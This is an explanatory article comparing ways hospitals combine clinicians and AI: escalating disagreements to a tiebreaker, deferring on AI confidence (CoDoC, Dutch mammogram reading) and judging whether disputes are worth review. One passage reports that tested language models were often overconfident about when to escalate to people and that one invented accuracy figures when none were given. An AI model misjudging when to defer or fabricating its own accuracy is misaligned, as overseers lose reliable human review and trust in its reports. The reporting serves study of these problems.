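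The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, while the advice method used one. Some of its advantage may come from the extra human work rather than from keeping the answers separate. An organisation would need to know what else it could do with that time, such as giving the first person longer to examine each case.

### How tiebreakers settled the disputes

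People and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases in the ten datasets. Disputes where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and disputes where it was wrong made up 13%. Tiebreakers supported the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

The 47% is worse than a coin toss, probably because the cases were hard. The first person had answered correctly, but whatever misled the AI often misled the next person too. Deference to the AI cannot explain the result, because the tiebreakers' judgments came from people who had not seen the AI's answers.

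These averages also show why it is difficult for the tree to improve on the AI. Tiebreakers corrected the AI in about 6% of all cases (47% of 13%) and wrongly overruled it in another 6% (29% of 21%). They settled about 62% of disputes correctly, the same share an organisation would have got right by always accepting the AI's answer. Always accepting the first person's answer would have been right in only 38%.

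The tree was therefore a clear improvement on a single person, but the tiebreakers added little or no accuracy to what the AI could achieve alone. The averages combine very different tasks, and many participants were online volunteers or paid workers rather than specialists. The results give reason not to assume that any second person will do, but they don't show how well a senior doctor would settle disputes in a clinic.

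### Practical reasons for using the tree

Supporters can accept some loss of accuracy because at least one person independently reaches every final answer in the tree, so the AI can never overrule everyone who looked at a case. The researchers argue that this matters in medicine and criminal justice, where the law may require someone to be accountable and people often want a human to make serious decisions. It also offers some protection if an AI fails unexpectedly on a new kind of patient or after a change of equipment, which can happen however accurate the AI has been in the past.

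Escalating every disagreement does not catch errors that the first reader and the AI both make, so an organisation worried about unexpected AI failures would also have to make sure its first readers stayed careful and skilled, even if the AI agreed with them nearly all the time.

The tree is also simple to set up. More elaborate methods learn from past cases how much weight to give a person and an AI, and may need new data if either changes. The tree compares two answers and needs no calibrated confidence scores. It can still need some data, because an organisation whose AI produces a score has to choose a threshold, and needs cases with known outcomes to choose it well.

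That threshold can reflect which errors matter most. At the lowest setting, the AI flags every case, so the tree clears a patient only if both people do. At the highest, the AI flags nothing, so the tree flags a patient only if both people do. In each of the six February datasets, at least one threshold produced more true positives and fewer false positives than the three-person vote.

A hospital that feared missed cancers could therefore choose a low threshold, but its tiebreakers would have more work. At the lowest threshold, they would review every patient whom the first person had not flagged, which in breast screening would be about 95% of the women.

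The tree may appeal to a hospital with few senior doctors mainly because of how it divides the work. Suppose a trainee and an AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They will agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong answer in 4% and disagree in 32%. The tree's overall accuracy then depends on how often the tiebreaker is right when they disagree.

| Tiebreaker's accuracy in disputed cases | Tree's overall accuracy |
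|---|---|
| 62% (the average in the ten datasets) | 83.8% |
| 80% (as good as the trainee usually is) | 89.6% |
| 95% | 94.4% |

A senior doctor who was right in 95% of disputes would bring the trainee's results close to the senior's while seeing only a third of the patients. But disputed cases are harder than average, so a doctor who is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on them.

In the spring paper, weaker performers did not always gain the most from the tree. In the rearrest task, the tree's advantage over AI advice was 11.5 points for the least accurate people and 0.4 points for the most accurate. But in one of the skin cancer datasets, the most accurate clinicians gained 8.4 points and the least accurate gained nothing. A hospital that wants to use the tree to support its trainees would have to test it on its own staff and cases.

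### Where the tree works badly

In the hotel review task, participants had little skill at telling genuine reviews from ones that paid workers had invented. They were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People and the AI disagreed on about 49% of the reviews, and a tiebreaker was little better than chance. If the errors were independent, the formula would put the tree's accuracy at about 70%, far below the AI's.

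Showing participants the AI's answer worked better when they also knew its accuracy. With both, they outperformed the tree by 6 points. When they saw only highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews, without the AI's answer, the tree did much better than they did. Escalating to another person makes sense only if that person has some ability to find the right answer. Otherwise, a further test or better evidence would be more useful than another opinion.

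The tree can also create a lot of work. Disputes ranged from 20% of cases, for expert endoscopists classifying growths in the colon, to 49%, for the hotel reviews. At those rates, a clinic that now uses one doctor per case would need 20% to 49% more human judgments, while a clinic that already uses two would need fewer than it does now.

These dispute rates do not apply directly to screening. Half of the deepfake videos were fake, and half of the lesions in one skin cancer study were melanomas. In the English screening records, however, fewer than 2% of the women had cancer, and the two human readers disagreed about only 4% of the women.

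The scoring rules affected the results too. In one dataset, ChatGPT 3.5 checked political headlines. It labelled 65% of the true headlines "unsure", and the researchers counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, which put its accuracy at 52%. In practice, an organisation could send those headlines to a person instead of treating them as disagreements.

Both 2026 papers reanalysed judgments that other researchers had collected, so nobody in them was breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. This might prompt a closer look, or it might bias the answer if the tiebreaker could guess which of them had flagged the case. The first person might also become less careful if they expected a colleague to review every dispute, and the tiebreaker would never see any extra mistakes that the AI also made.

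## The case for escalating on the AI's confidence

The hybrid confirmation tree cannot escalate a case until a person has judged it, whereas an AI can score a case as soon as the images arrive. A hospital that escalates on the AI's confidence can therefore decide in advance who should read the case, how urgently, and whether anyone needs to read it at all. Scores also rank cases, whereas disagreement only divides them into two groups. A department can therefore review as many of the lowest-confidence cases as it has time for, whether that is 500 one week or 300 the next.

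In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022), Norwegian researchers estimated how much reading a ranking could save radiologists. An AI scored 122,969 past screening examinations from 1 (least suspicious) to 10 (most suspicious). They then calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only the examinations with higher scores and the programme had treated the rest as normal.

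| Examinations that two radiologists read | Reading saved | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers detected per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 32 | 6.1 |
| Scores 6 to 10 | 50% | 26 | 6.0 |
| Score 10 only | About 90% | 12 | 5.3 |

Halving the reading would have missed about one in 60 of the detected cancers, and cutting it by 90% would have missed about one in eight. In a programme that now uses two readers, any rule that starts with a human reading can save at most half the work.

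### From a score to a decision

To set up a confidence rule, a hospital first gets the AI's confidence scores on past cases and checks the scores' calibration against the known outcomes. It then chooses a cutoff. The AI decides new cases when its confidence is above the cutoff, and a person decides the rest.

The best cutoff depends on what mistakes and human time cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a formula for it. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right, *W* the cost of a wrong answer and *L* the cost of a person's time. Letting the AI decide costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, while escalating costs *L*. The hospital should therefore escalate when

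*p* < 1 − *L*/*W*

The confidence cutoff for escalating is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a human judgment, and 99.9% if it costs a thousand times as much. An AI that overstates its confidence by 10 points would pass the 75% cutoff when its real chance of being right was 65%.

This formula assumes the person is always right. If the person would get the case wrong with probability *e*, the expected loss from escalating is *L* + *e* × *W*, and the cutoff falls to 1 − *e* − *L*/*W*. Since people and AI often struggle with the same cases, *e* may be high on the cases where the AI is least confident.

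Besides being well calibrated, a useful confidence score must separate women who have cancer from those who don't. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and an AI ignores the images and gives every woman a 0.8% risk. It would be perfectly calibrated and 99.2% confident in every "no cancer" answer, but it would never find a tumour. The "cancer" and "no cancer" answers also need different cutoffs, since 90% confidence that a woman has cancer is ample for recalling her, but 90% confidence that she doesn't is far too low for sending her home.

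### Decision referral in Germany

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a rule with two cutoffs. The AI cleared mammograms that scored below the lower cutoff and flagged those above the upper one, and a radiologist read the rest. The team called this approach "decision referral" and simulated it on past German examinations, including 82,851 from two screening sites that were not involved in the AI's development.

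| Method | Share the AI clears as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, saving the most reading | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, finding the most cancers | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The main setting of decision referral outperformed the radiologist on both measures, even though the AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both. This was possible because the AI was more accurate when it was confident. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.951 across all examinations and 0.982 on the confident ones. The AUC is the chance that the AI scores a randomly chosen woman with cancer above a randomly chosen woman without it.

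The sensitivity figures are inflated because the study counted only cancers that screening had detected, leaving out any that both original readers had missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI answer. In practice, the team intended the AI to warn radiologists when they had not flagged a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, which amounts to escalating a disagreement when the AI is confident. Vara, the company developing the AI, funded the study.

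German screening sites have since used this kind of AI in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI marked mammograms as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and gave no prediction for the rest.

### Learning to defer

A low confidence score indicates that the AI may be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer addresses this by training a model to predict whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), sets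 out the method in full.

CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease in each past case. It doesn't need the image or access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product. For each possible score, CoDoC estimates what the hospital would gain by deferring to the clinician.

Consider a score at which the AI would answer "no disease". Deferring gains the sick patients whom the clinician would catch, but it also adds the healthy patients whom the clinician would wrongly flag. Let *f*₁ be how common the score is among patients with the disease and *f*₀ how common it is among those without it. At that score, clinicians flag a share *s* of the sick patients and a share *g* of the healthy ones. The hospital chooses a weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, for how much it values sensitivity over specificity. Then:

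gain from deferring = *λ* × *f*₁ × *s* − (1 − *λ*) × *f*₀ × *g*

CoDoC defers to the clinician if the gain from deferring is positive. Where the AI would answer "disease", the gain rises with the number of false alarms the clinician would avoid and falls with the number of sick patients the clinician would miss. As a result, CoDoC usually sends the clinician the cases whose AI scores fall in a middle band.

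Few patients have the disease at any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when the team had fewer than about a thousand cases to learn from. With more data, searching for the best pair of cutoffs worked about as well.

The team tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women. When the cases it deferred went to the usual two readers and arbitration, CoDoC reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, without reducing sensitivity. The paper's headline figure is 25% fewer false positives, but those specificities imply a reduction closer to 20%.

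The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It improved specificity for three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but did not help the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let the rule defer in up to ten separate bands of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with these advantages, the rule barely improved on the AI alone. For those two systems, no rule based only on the score could have found many cases where the radiologist was the better judge.

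*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) compared learning to defer with escalating uncertain cases. One task was to predict from medical records whether patients had other illnesses. Learning to defer raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.70 to 0.82, but had to defer about half of the patients. Escalating on uncertainty alone helped only slightly.

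Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe CoDoC as theoretical work because it used only historical data and no clinician had worked with it. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system that decides when to rely on an AI to grade liver scarring. The system cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

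### Hybrid reading in the Netherlands

A neural network can give an extreme probability even when small changes to the network would alter its answer. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, looked for this instability by running a network several times on the same suspicious region, randomly skipping some of its layers each time. They averaged the resulting probabilities and calculated the entropy of the average:

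entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the average probability of cancer. Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. If every run gives a 2% chance of cancer, the entropy is 0.14. If half the runs give 2% and half give 60%, the average is 31% and the entropy is 0.89, so the case counts as uncertain even though some runs were confident. At the radiologists' level of specificity, the network's sensitivity was 92% across all the regions and 97% on the half with the lowest entropy.

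In August 2025 the same group published a larger test, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, in *Radiology*. The journal's publisher, RSNA, summarizes the main results in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The researchers used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018, choosing the cutoffs on half of the data and testing them on the other half. When the entropy for the most suspicious region was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

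| | Double reading | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's results were certain for 38% of the examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 on these and 0.87 on the others, so entropy identified the cases that the AI classified more accurately. The certain group had a slightly higher cancer rate, at 9.8 per 1,000 examinations against 8.6 in the uncertain group, because the AI can give a certain result for an obvious tumour as well as for a normal breast. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result.

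The AI would have made the decision without a radiologist for 19% of the recalled women. Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also check the AI's recalls. That would add very little work, because 19% of 23.6 recalls per 1,000 is only four or five extra mammograms. Checking every mammogram that the AI clears would remove most of the saving in work.

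The study replayed old decisions, and radiologists who read only the difficult mammograms may behave differently. Verboom told the medical news outlet AJMC (2025) that the figures would not carry over exactly to other countries. In the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is less human work to save.

### Cutoffs that adapt

The researchers didn't change the Dutch cutoffs after choosing them. But every escalated case produces a human answer, which could improve both the AI and the cutoff. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses these answers to do both. It first corrects the AI's answer using human answers to similar cases. For instance, if a driving system has misjudged pedestrians at one junction, the method makes it more cautious at similar ones.

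The method then sets a confidence gate for the new case. It gives each past case a score of 0 if the AI was right, or the AI's confidence if it was wrong, so the most confident mistakes score highest. It sets the gate high enough that the share of past cases scoring above it is at most half the tolerated error rate. Suppose the hospital tolerates errors in 5% of cases and the AI was wrong in 10% of past ones. Then at most 2.5% of past cases can score above the gate, which is a quarter of the AI's mistakes. The gate rises if versions of the model trained on different parts of the data disagree about the new case. The method also sends people some cases mainly to learn from their answers.

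In a test on videos of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5%, the method escalated 21.7% of cases, while a fixed rule based on the AI's original confidence escalated 57.1%. Across four datasets, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with. The datasets' own labels served as the human answers.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at every step, the probability of a wrong final answer is no higher than the chosen tolerance. This holds however poor the original AI is, but only on average across all cases. A system could meet a 5% tolerance while being wrong on 2% of cases in nine-tenths of the population and 32% in the remaining tenth. In the team's driving test, average error stayed below the target in all six kinds of situation they examined, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

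The proof also assumes that the human is always right and that new cases come from the same source as old ones. A new scanner could suddenly make the second assumption false. Because cancer is rare in screening, a system that cleared every woman would easily meet a 5% error tolerance. A screening programme would therefore need a separate limit on missed cancers.

### Confident errors

Under a confidence rule, nobody reviews a case that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. The Dutch study found one cancer that radiologists had detected but the AI would have confidently cleared. The first radiologist saw nothing wrong with the 52-year-old woman's mammogram, but the second found it suspicious, and their disagreement sent the case to a further reviewer for arbitration. She was then recalled and found to have ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI's entropy for her case was 0.57, low enough that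 no radiologist would have reviewed it under the confidence rule.

The AI missed other cancers in the examinations it was certain about. Its sensitivity on these examinations was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. There were 9.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, of which the AI missed about 1.4 and the radiologists about 1.1. The radiologists had probably also missed most of the cancers that the AI missed, so escalating disagreements would not have caught those either.

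Confidence can be much less informative than this. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* (2025) compared four strategies for liver cancer screening. In two of them, half of the roughly 500 errors had an entropy below 0.094, which for a yes/no answer means about 99% confidence. Escalating only cases below 99% confidence would therefore have missed about half of these errors. The other two strategies made slightly fewer errors, and their errors came with much lower confidence.

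Language models may also misjudge when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would consider a comment toxic. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In some runs, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on cases of that kind, to chart how often it escalated at each level of accuracy. They then withheld this information and used the chart to infer the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated.

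By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The measure infers confidence from the models' behaviour rather than from reported scores, and a model may escalate for reasons unrelated to confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

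The models also differed in how much risk they would accept. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when told that accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For two other models, the estimated threshold was above 100%, so they would escalate more than half the time even if told that accuracy was 100%. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. An organisation that replaced one model with another could therefore see its escalations multiply or nearly stop, even if both models were equally accurate.

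Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, and giving it more room to reason, raised the share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. Training another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected costs raised its share to 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made figures up and its share fell to about 84%, because the training had taught it how to use a probability of being right but not how to estimate one.

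### Recalibrating on local data

Supporters of confidence rules reply that a hospital can correct an overconfident AI with its own data. If answers given with 99% confidence are right 95% of the time, the hospital can treat 99% as 95% and send more cases to people. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a version of this in an American population that their mammography AI had not trained on. The AI was less accurate there, but CoDoC adjusted after learning from 8,783 local examinations. The combination had a specificity 3.2 points higher than the local radiologists and used 55% fewer human readings. The team reports some improvement with as few as 40 local cases.

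However, recalibration cannot separate cases that have the same score. If an AI gives 99% to both its mistakes and its correct answers, and that number is changed to 95%, either all of those cases go to people or none do. A single correction also would not have fixed GPT-5-mini, which was too confident on some tasks and not confident enough on others.

A hospital may also have too few cancers to set a cutoff reliably. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained an AI on American and Australian mammograms and applied it to screening data from Newfoundland. They wanted to leave as many mammograms as possible unread while keeping sensitivity at 98% or more. They reset the cutoff on a fifth of the Newfoundland cases and tested it on the rest. A conventionally trained AI still missed the sensitivity target. A version trained to keep cancers away from the cutoff met the target, but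 could leave only 13% of the mammograms unread.

One fifth of the data was used to set the cutoff, and it contained about 30 women with cancer. Missing even one of them would have put sensitivity below 98%, so the cutoff depended on the cancer with the lowest score. If screening detects 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital would need to screen more than 4,000 women to find 30 with cancer. To be 99% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unread mammograms show cancer, the hospital would need about 4,600 of them, even if none turned out to show cancer.

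By the time a hospital has collected this evidence, its scanners, software or patients may have changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the new data differed from the old. Staff can spot some changes quickly, such as a sudden rise in the share of high scores. But they may have to wait years for data on interval cancers before they can tell whether the AI has become less accurate.

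A confidence rule makes this monitoring harder, because nobody reads the cases the AI is most confident about. The hospital can have people read a random sample of them, but confident errors are rare. At the Dutch rate of 1.4 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations the AI was certain about, a yearly sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two missed cancers on average, and the radiologists might overlook those too.

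## The case that most disagreements are not worth escalating

Sceptics think that reviewing every disagreement wastes time, much as searching a random sample for rare errors does. If the AI is nearly always wrong when it disagrees, reviewers will mostly confirm reports that were already right. Other disagreements concern wording, details too small to affect treatment, or choices on which good doctors differ. Sceptics therefore judge review by its yield, the share of reviewed cases in which it finds an error that matters.

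### How rarely a review finds something important

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, measured the yield of reviewing disagreements at two Dutch hospitals. They ran a commercial AI on 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed their reports, so the AI could not have influenced the reports. The software extracted the findings from each report and listed the X-rays where the AI had detected something the report did not mention. A radiologist working for the AI's manufacturer reviewed the whole list, and the hospitals' own radiologists then checked the cases this reviewer had picked out.

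| Stage | X-rays | Share of disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI and report differ | 5,289 | 100% |
| External reviewer identifies a clinically relevant missed finding | 47 | 0.9% |
| Hospital radiologist confirms it | 35 | 0.7% |

The 35 confirmed findings were 25 possible lung nodules, six small pneumothoraces (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and four consolidations (patches of lung filled with fluid or other material). The hospitals rejected the other 12 because the finding was not clearly there, was already known and unchanged, or did not matter. Serious misses, like cancers in screening, were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them.

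An English trial produced a much larger set of reviews. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The AI and the human report disagreed on 28,261 of them (30%). Experienced staff reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 (81%). The abstract gives 6,750 cases with "actionable findings", but 1,756 of those were never reviewed, so the correct figure is 4,994. Even those were not all mistakes, since a report could mention a suspected cancer and still differ from the AI about heart size. The researchers knew of only a few definite errors by the person reporting, although they had not finished counting.

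However, the people writing these reports could see the AI's findings. If the AI pointed out something they had missed, they could add it, and the case would never become a dispute. In most of the remaining disputes, a person had already had the chance to consider the AI's answer and reject it. Their low yield is therefore weak evidence of what a hospital would find by comparing independent judgments.

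Some of the rejected warnings may have mattered, too. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients. For 53 of them, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the report had not, and the median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had marked it as abnormal. The AI may not always have flagged the cancer itself, and some of these tumours may have been impossible to identify on the X-ray. Still, a reviewer who recognised even some of them could have saved those patients weeks of waiting.

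### When the AI is weak

A less accurate AI creates more disputes in which the human is right. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial AI on 336 images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. The AI's makers had not trained it specifically for this disease, which can make bones look unusual. Seven radiologists read the same images without the AI. In 86 instances at least five of the seven contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and marked one that did not exist in the other 24.

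A hospital that escalated such cases would mostly be asking a senior doctor to correct the AI. But an ordinary dispute involves one radiologist, who is more likely to be wrong than five who agree. When the seven radiologists reread the images at least eight weeks later with the AI's answers, each changed an average of 50 image readings. About 37 of these changes matched the AI's answer, and about 31 of the 37 were correct. The radiologists' average accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, even though the AI alone was only 74.8% accurate.

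The AI could help despite being less accurate because it made different mistakes. The radiologists often saw fractures that were not there, and the AI's negative answers prompted them to reconsider. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the unaided round came first. Even so, an AI that was right in only 10 of 86 disagreements with a majority of radiologists could help a single radiologist.

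In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) looked at why an AI for detecting bleeding in the skull disagreed with radiologists. At a British company that reports scans remotely, auditors disagreed with the AI on 85 of 1,315 head scans. They classed 69 of these as false alarms, caused most often by the patient moving or the AI mistaking a tumour or a calcium deposit for blood. The AI had missed bleeding in the other 16, though the auditors considered none of it significant. The team treated the auditor's opinion as the truth, so these figures can't be used to work out how often the humans were wrong. The auditors had also seen the AI's output before giving their verdict.

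Comparing AIs on the same scans better shows how much an AI's quality matters. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, did this with 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 of the 176 haemorrhages the researchers confirmed. The table compares two of the AIs as a check on those first readings.

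| | Aidoc's AI | An unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed haemorrhages it flagged | 17 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| False alarms | 39 | 94 |
| Reviews needed per missed haemorrhage, at most | 3.3 | 32 |

With the same patients and first readers, a reviewer would have found about ten times as many errors per warning with one product as with the other. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) gives another example of a high yield. Radiologists who could consult an AI disagreed with it in 144 of 1,143 cases. In 57 of these, the AI had found a fracture that the radiologist missed, and in 37 the radiologist had found one that the AI missed. The 57 cases are a yield of about 40%, which is hard to dismiss as noise, so the 0.9% yield from the Dutch X-rays does not represent disagreements in general.

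### Differences of wording and detail

Some disagreements arise from how researchers compare the answers. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found differences in 546. A senior chest radiologist reviewed the differences and sided with the original report in all but two.

The dispute rate was high partly because the AI and the report had to match on the presence, number, size and location of the nodules, so a scan with several nodules gave them many chances to differ. In 206 of the disputed scans, the differences concerned only nodules or details unlikely to change the patient's care, such as whether a minor nodule measured 5 mm or 8 mm. The team classed the other 340 disputes as potentially important, and 180 of those were about whether a nodule was there at all. The team may have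 classed too many disputes as potentially important, because the paper gives 6 mm as the usual minimum for an important nodule, yet two of its examples of these disputes involve nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

The result of 544 out of 546 probably overstates how often the radiologists were right in these disputes. They could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports, and the reviewer could see both answers when judging each dispute. A reviewer who had to describe the nodules before seeing either answer might have sided with the AI more often.

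Free-text reports cause further false disputes. Topff and colleagues found vague phrases such as "known extensive disease" in 94 of 529 sampled reports. A radiologist who writes this may have seen every abnormality the AI marked, but the software cannot match the phrase to a particular finding. A hospital could avoid many of these disputes by having radiologists record the important findings in a fixed format.

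How often an AI and doctors disagree also depends on how many options they have. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews studies that compared AI recommendations with those of cancer boards, groups of specialists who meet to plan patients' treatment. In one of these studies, Birsin and colleagues gave ChatGPT the cases of 179 people with stage II colon cancer. It agreed with the board on 70.4% of them when there were three options (no further treatment, a milder chemotherapy or a stronger one), and on 91.1% when the only question was whether to give chemotherapy. About seven in ten of the original disagreements were therefore over which chemotherapy to use. That choice still matters to the patient, but a board with little time might start with the cases in which the AI would give chemotherapy and the doctors would not.

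### What the clinician knows

A doctor and an AI can also disagree because they have different information. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while without one the doctor has more reason to worry about cancer. An AI that receives only the image cannot take the patient's cough into account, and without the earlier X-rays it cannot identify a shadow as an old scar. In such cases the AI's answer may be sensible given the information it has, and a second doctor will only repeat what the first already knew.

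Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much this extra information helps. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, and randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

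The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict, an improvement of roughly one percentage point on an average error of about 22. It did not significantly change the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's. Missing history therefore explained little of the disagreement in this experiment, although it might explain more where the AI also lacks earlier images.

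The AI was an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor who contradicts the AI is drawing on knowledge the AI lacks. But the radiologists did have useful knowledge of their own. The best combination of their estimates and the AI's predictions would have raised the AUC from the AI's 0.85 to 0.88.

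Sceptics can also argue that escalation may introduce errors, besides taking reviewers' time. In the experiment, when radiologists were confident that an abnormality was absent, showing them the AI's prediction made their answers worse on average. Asking the same doctor to reconsider after every disagreement could therefore turn some correct answers into mistakes. This is a reason to choose carefully who reviews a dispute and what they see, as well as how many disputes to review.

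Differences in information probably matter more in choosing a treatment than in reading an image. In the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, AI recommendations matched those of ordinary cancer boards in 62% to 76% of cases. Some boards rejected the AI's advice because of a patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, which were missing from the AI's input. Adding these facts and running the AI again would be cheaper than convening more specialists. Liu and colleagues stress that agreement with a board does not prove the AI right, because boards make mistakes and disagree with one another.

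Birsin and colleagues' results are harder for sceptics to explain. When the board saw its disputed cases again with the AI's recommendations, it changed its decision in about half of them. Most of the changes added chemotherapy for patients whom the board had planned only to monitor. Nobody knows whether those patients did better as a result, and the board may have deferred to the AI, but by the board's own judgment many of these disputes were worth another look.

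### Disagreements without one right answer

Escalation works best if there is a right answer for the reviewer to find. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that many medical decisions have no such answer. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Clinical guidelines do not settle the matter, because treatment could cause serious bleeding and the clot might do no harm.

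Other philosophers have proposed that the doctor should defer to the AI, that the doctor should be free to overrule it, or that a second doctor should decide. Kempt and Nagel call the last proposal the "rule of disagreement", and it closely resembles the hybrid confirmation tree. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second doctor may take too long when a clot needs prompt treatment. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving the hospital with three recommendations instead of two. Pozzi and colleagues think doctors should first work out what the disagreement is about. The table applies their distinctions to the patient with the clot and adds a suitable response to each.

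| Source of disagreement | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | The AI uses the scan, while the doctor has also seen that the patient is stable | Consider both kinds of evidence together |
| How much weight the evidence and risks deserve | Both know about the earlier bleeding, but the doctor takes it more seriously | Compare the risks of each treatment or adjust the dose |
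| Which values should guide the decision | The AI's advice puts preventing clots first, but the patient is more afraid of bleeding | Explain the options and ask the patient |

These sources can overlap, and a doctor and an AI can accept the same evidence but still recommend different treatments. In the example, the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had suggested at first. A tiebreaker limited to the two original answers could not have chosen this. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard procedure for every disagreement. They add that even an unresolved disagreement can be useful, because it may alert the doctor to real uncertainty and encourage caution.

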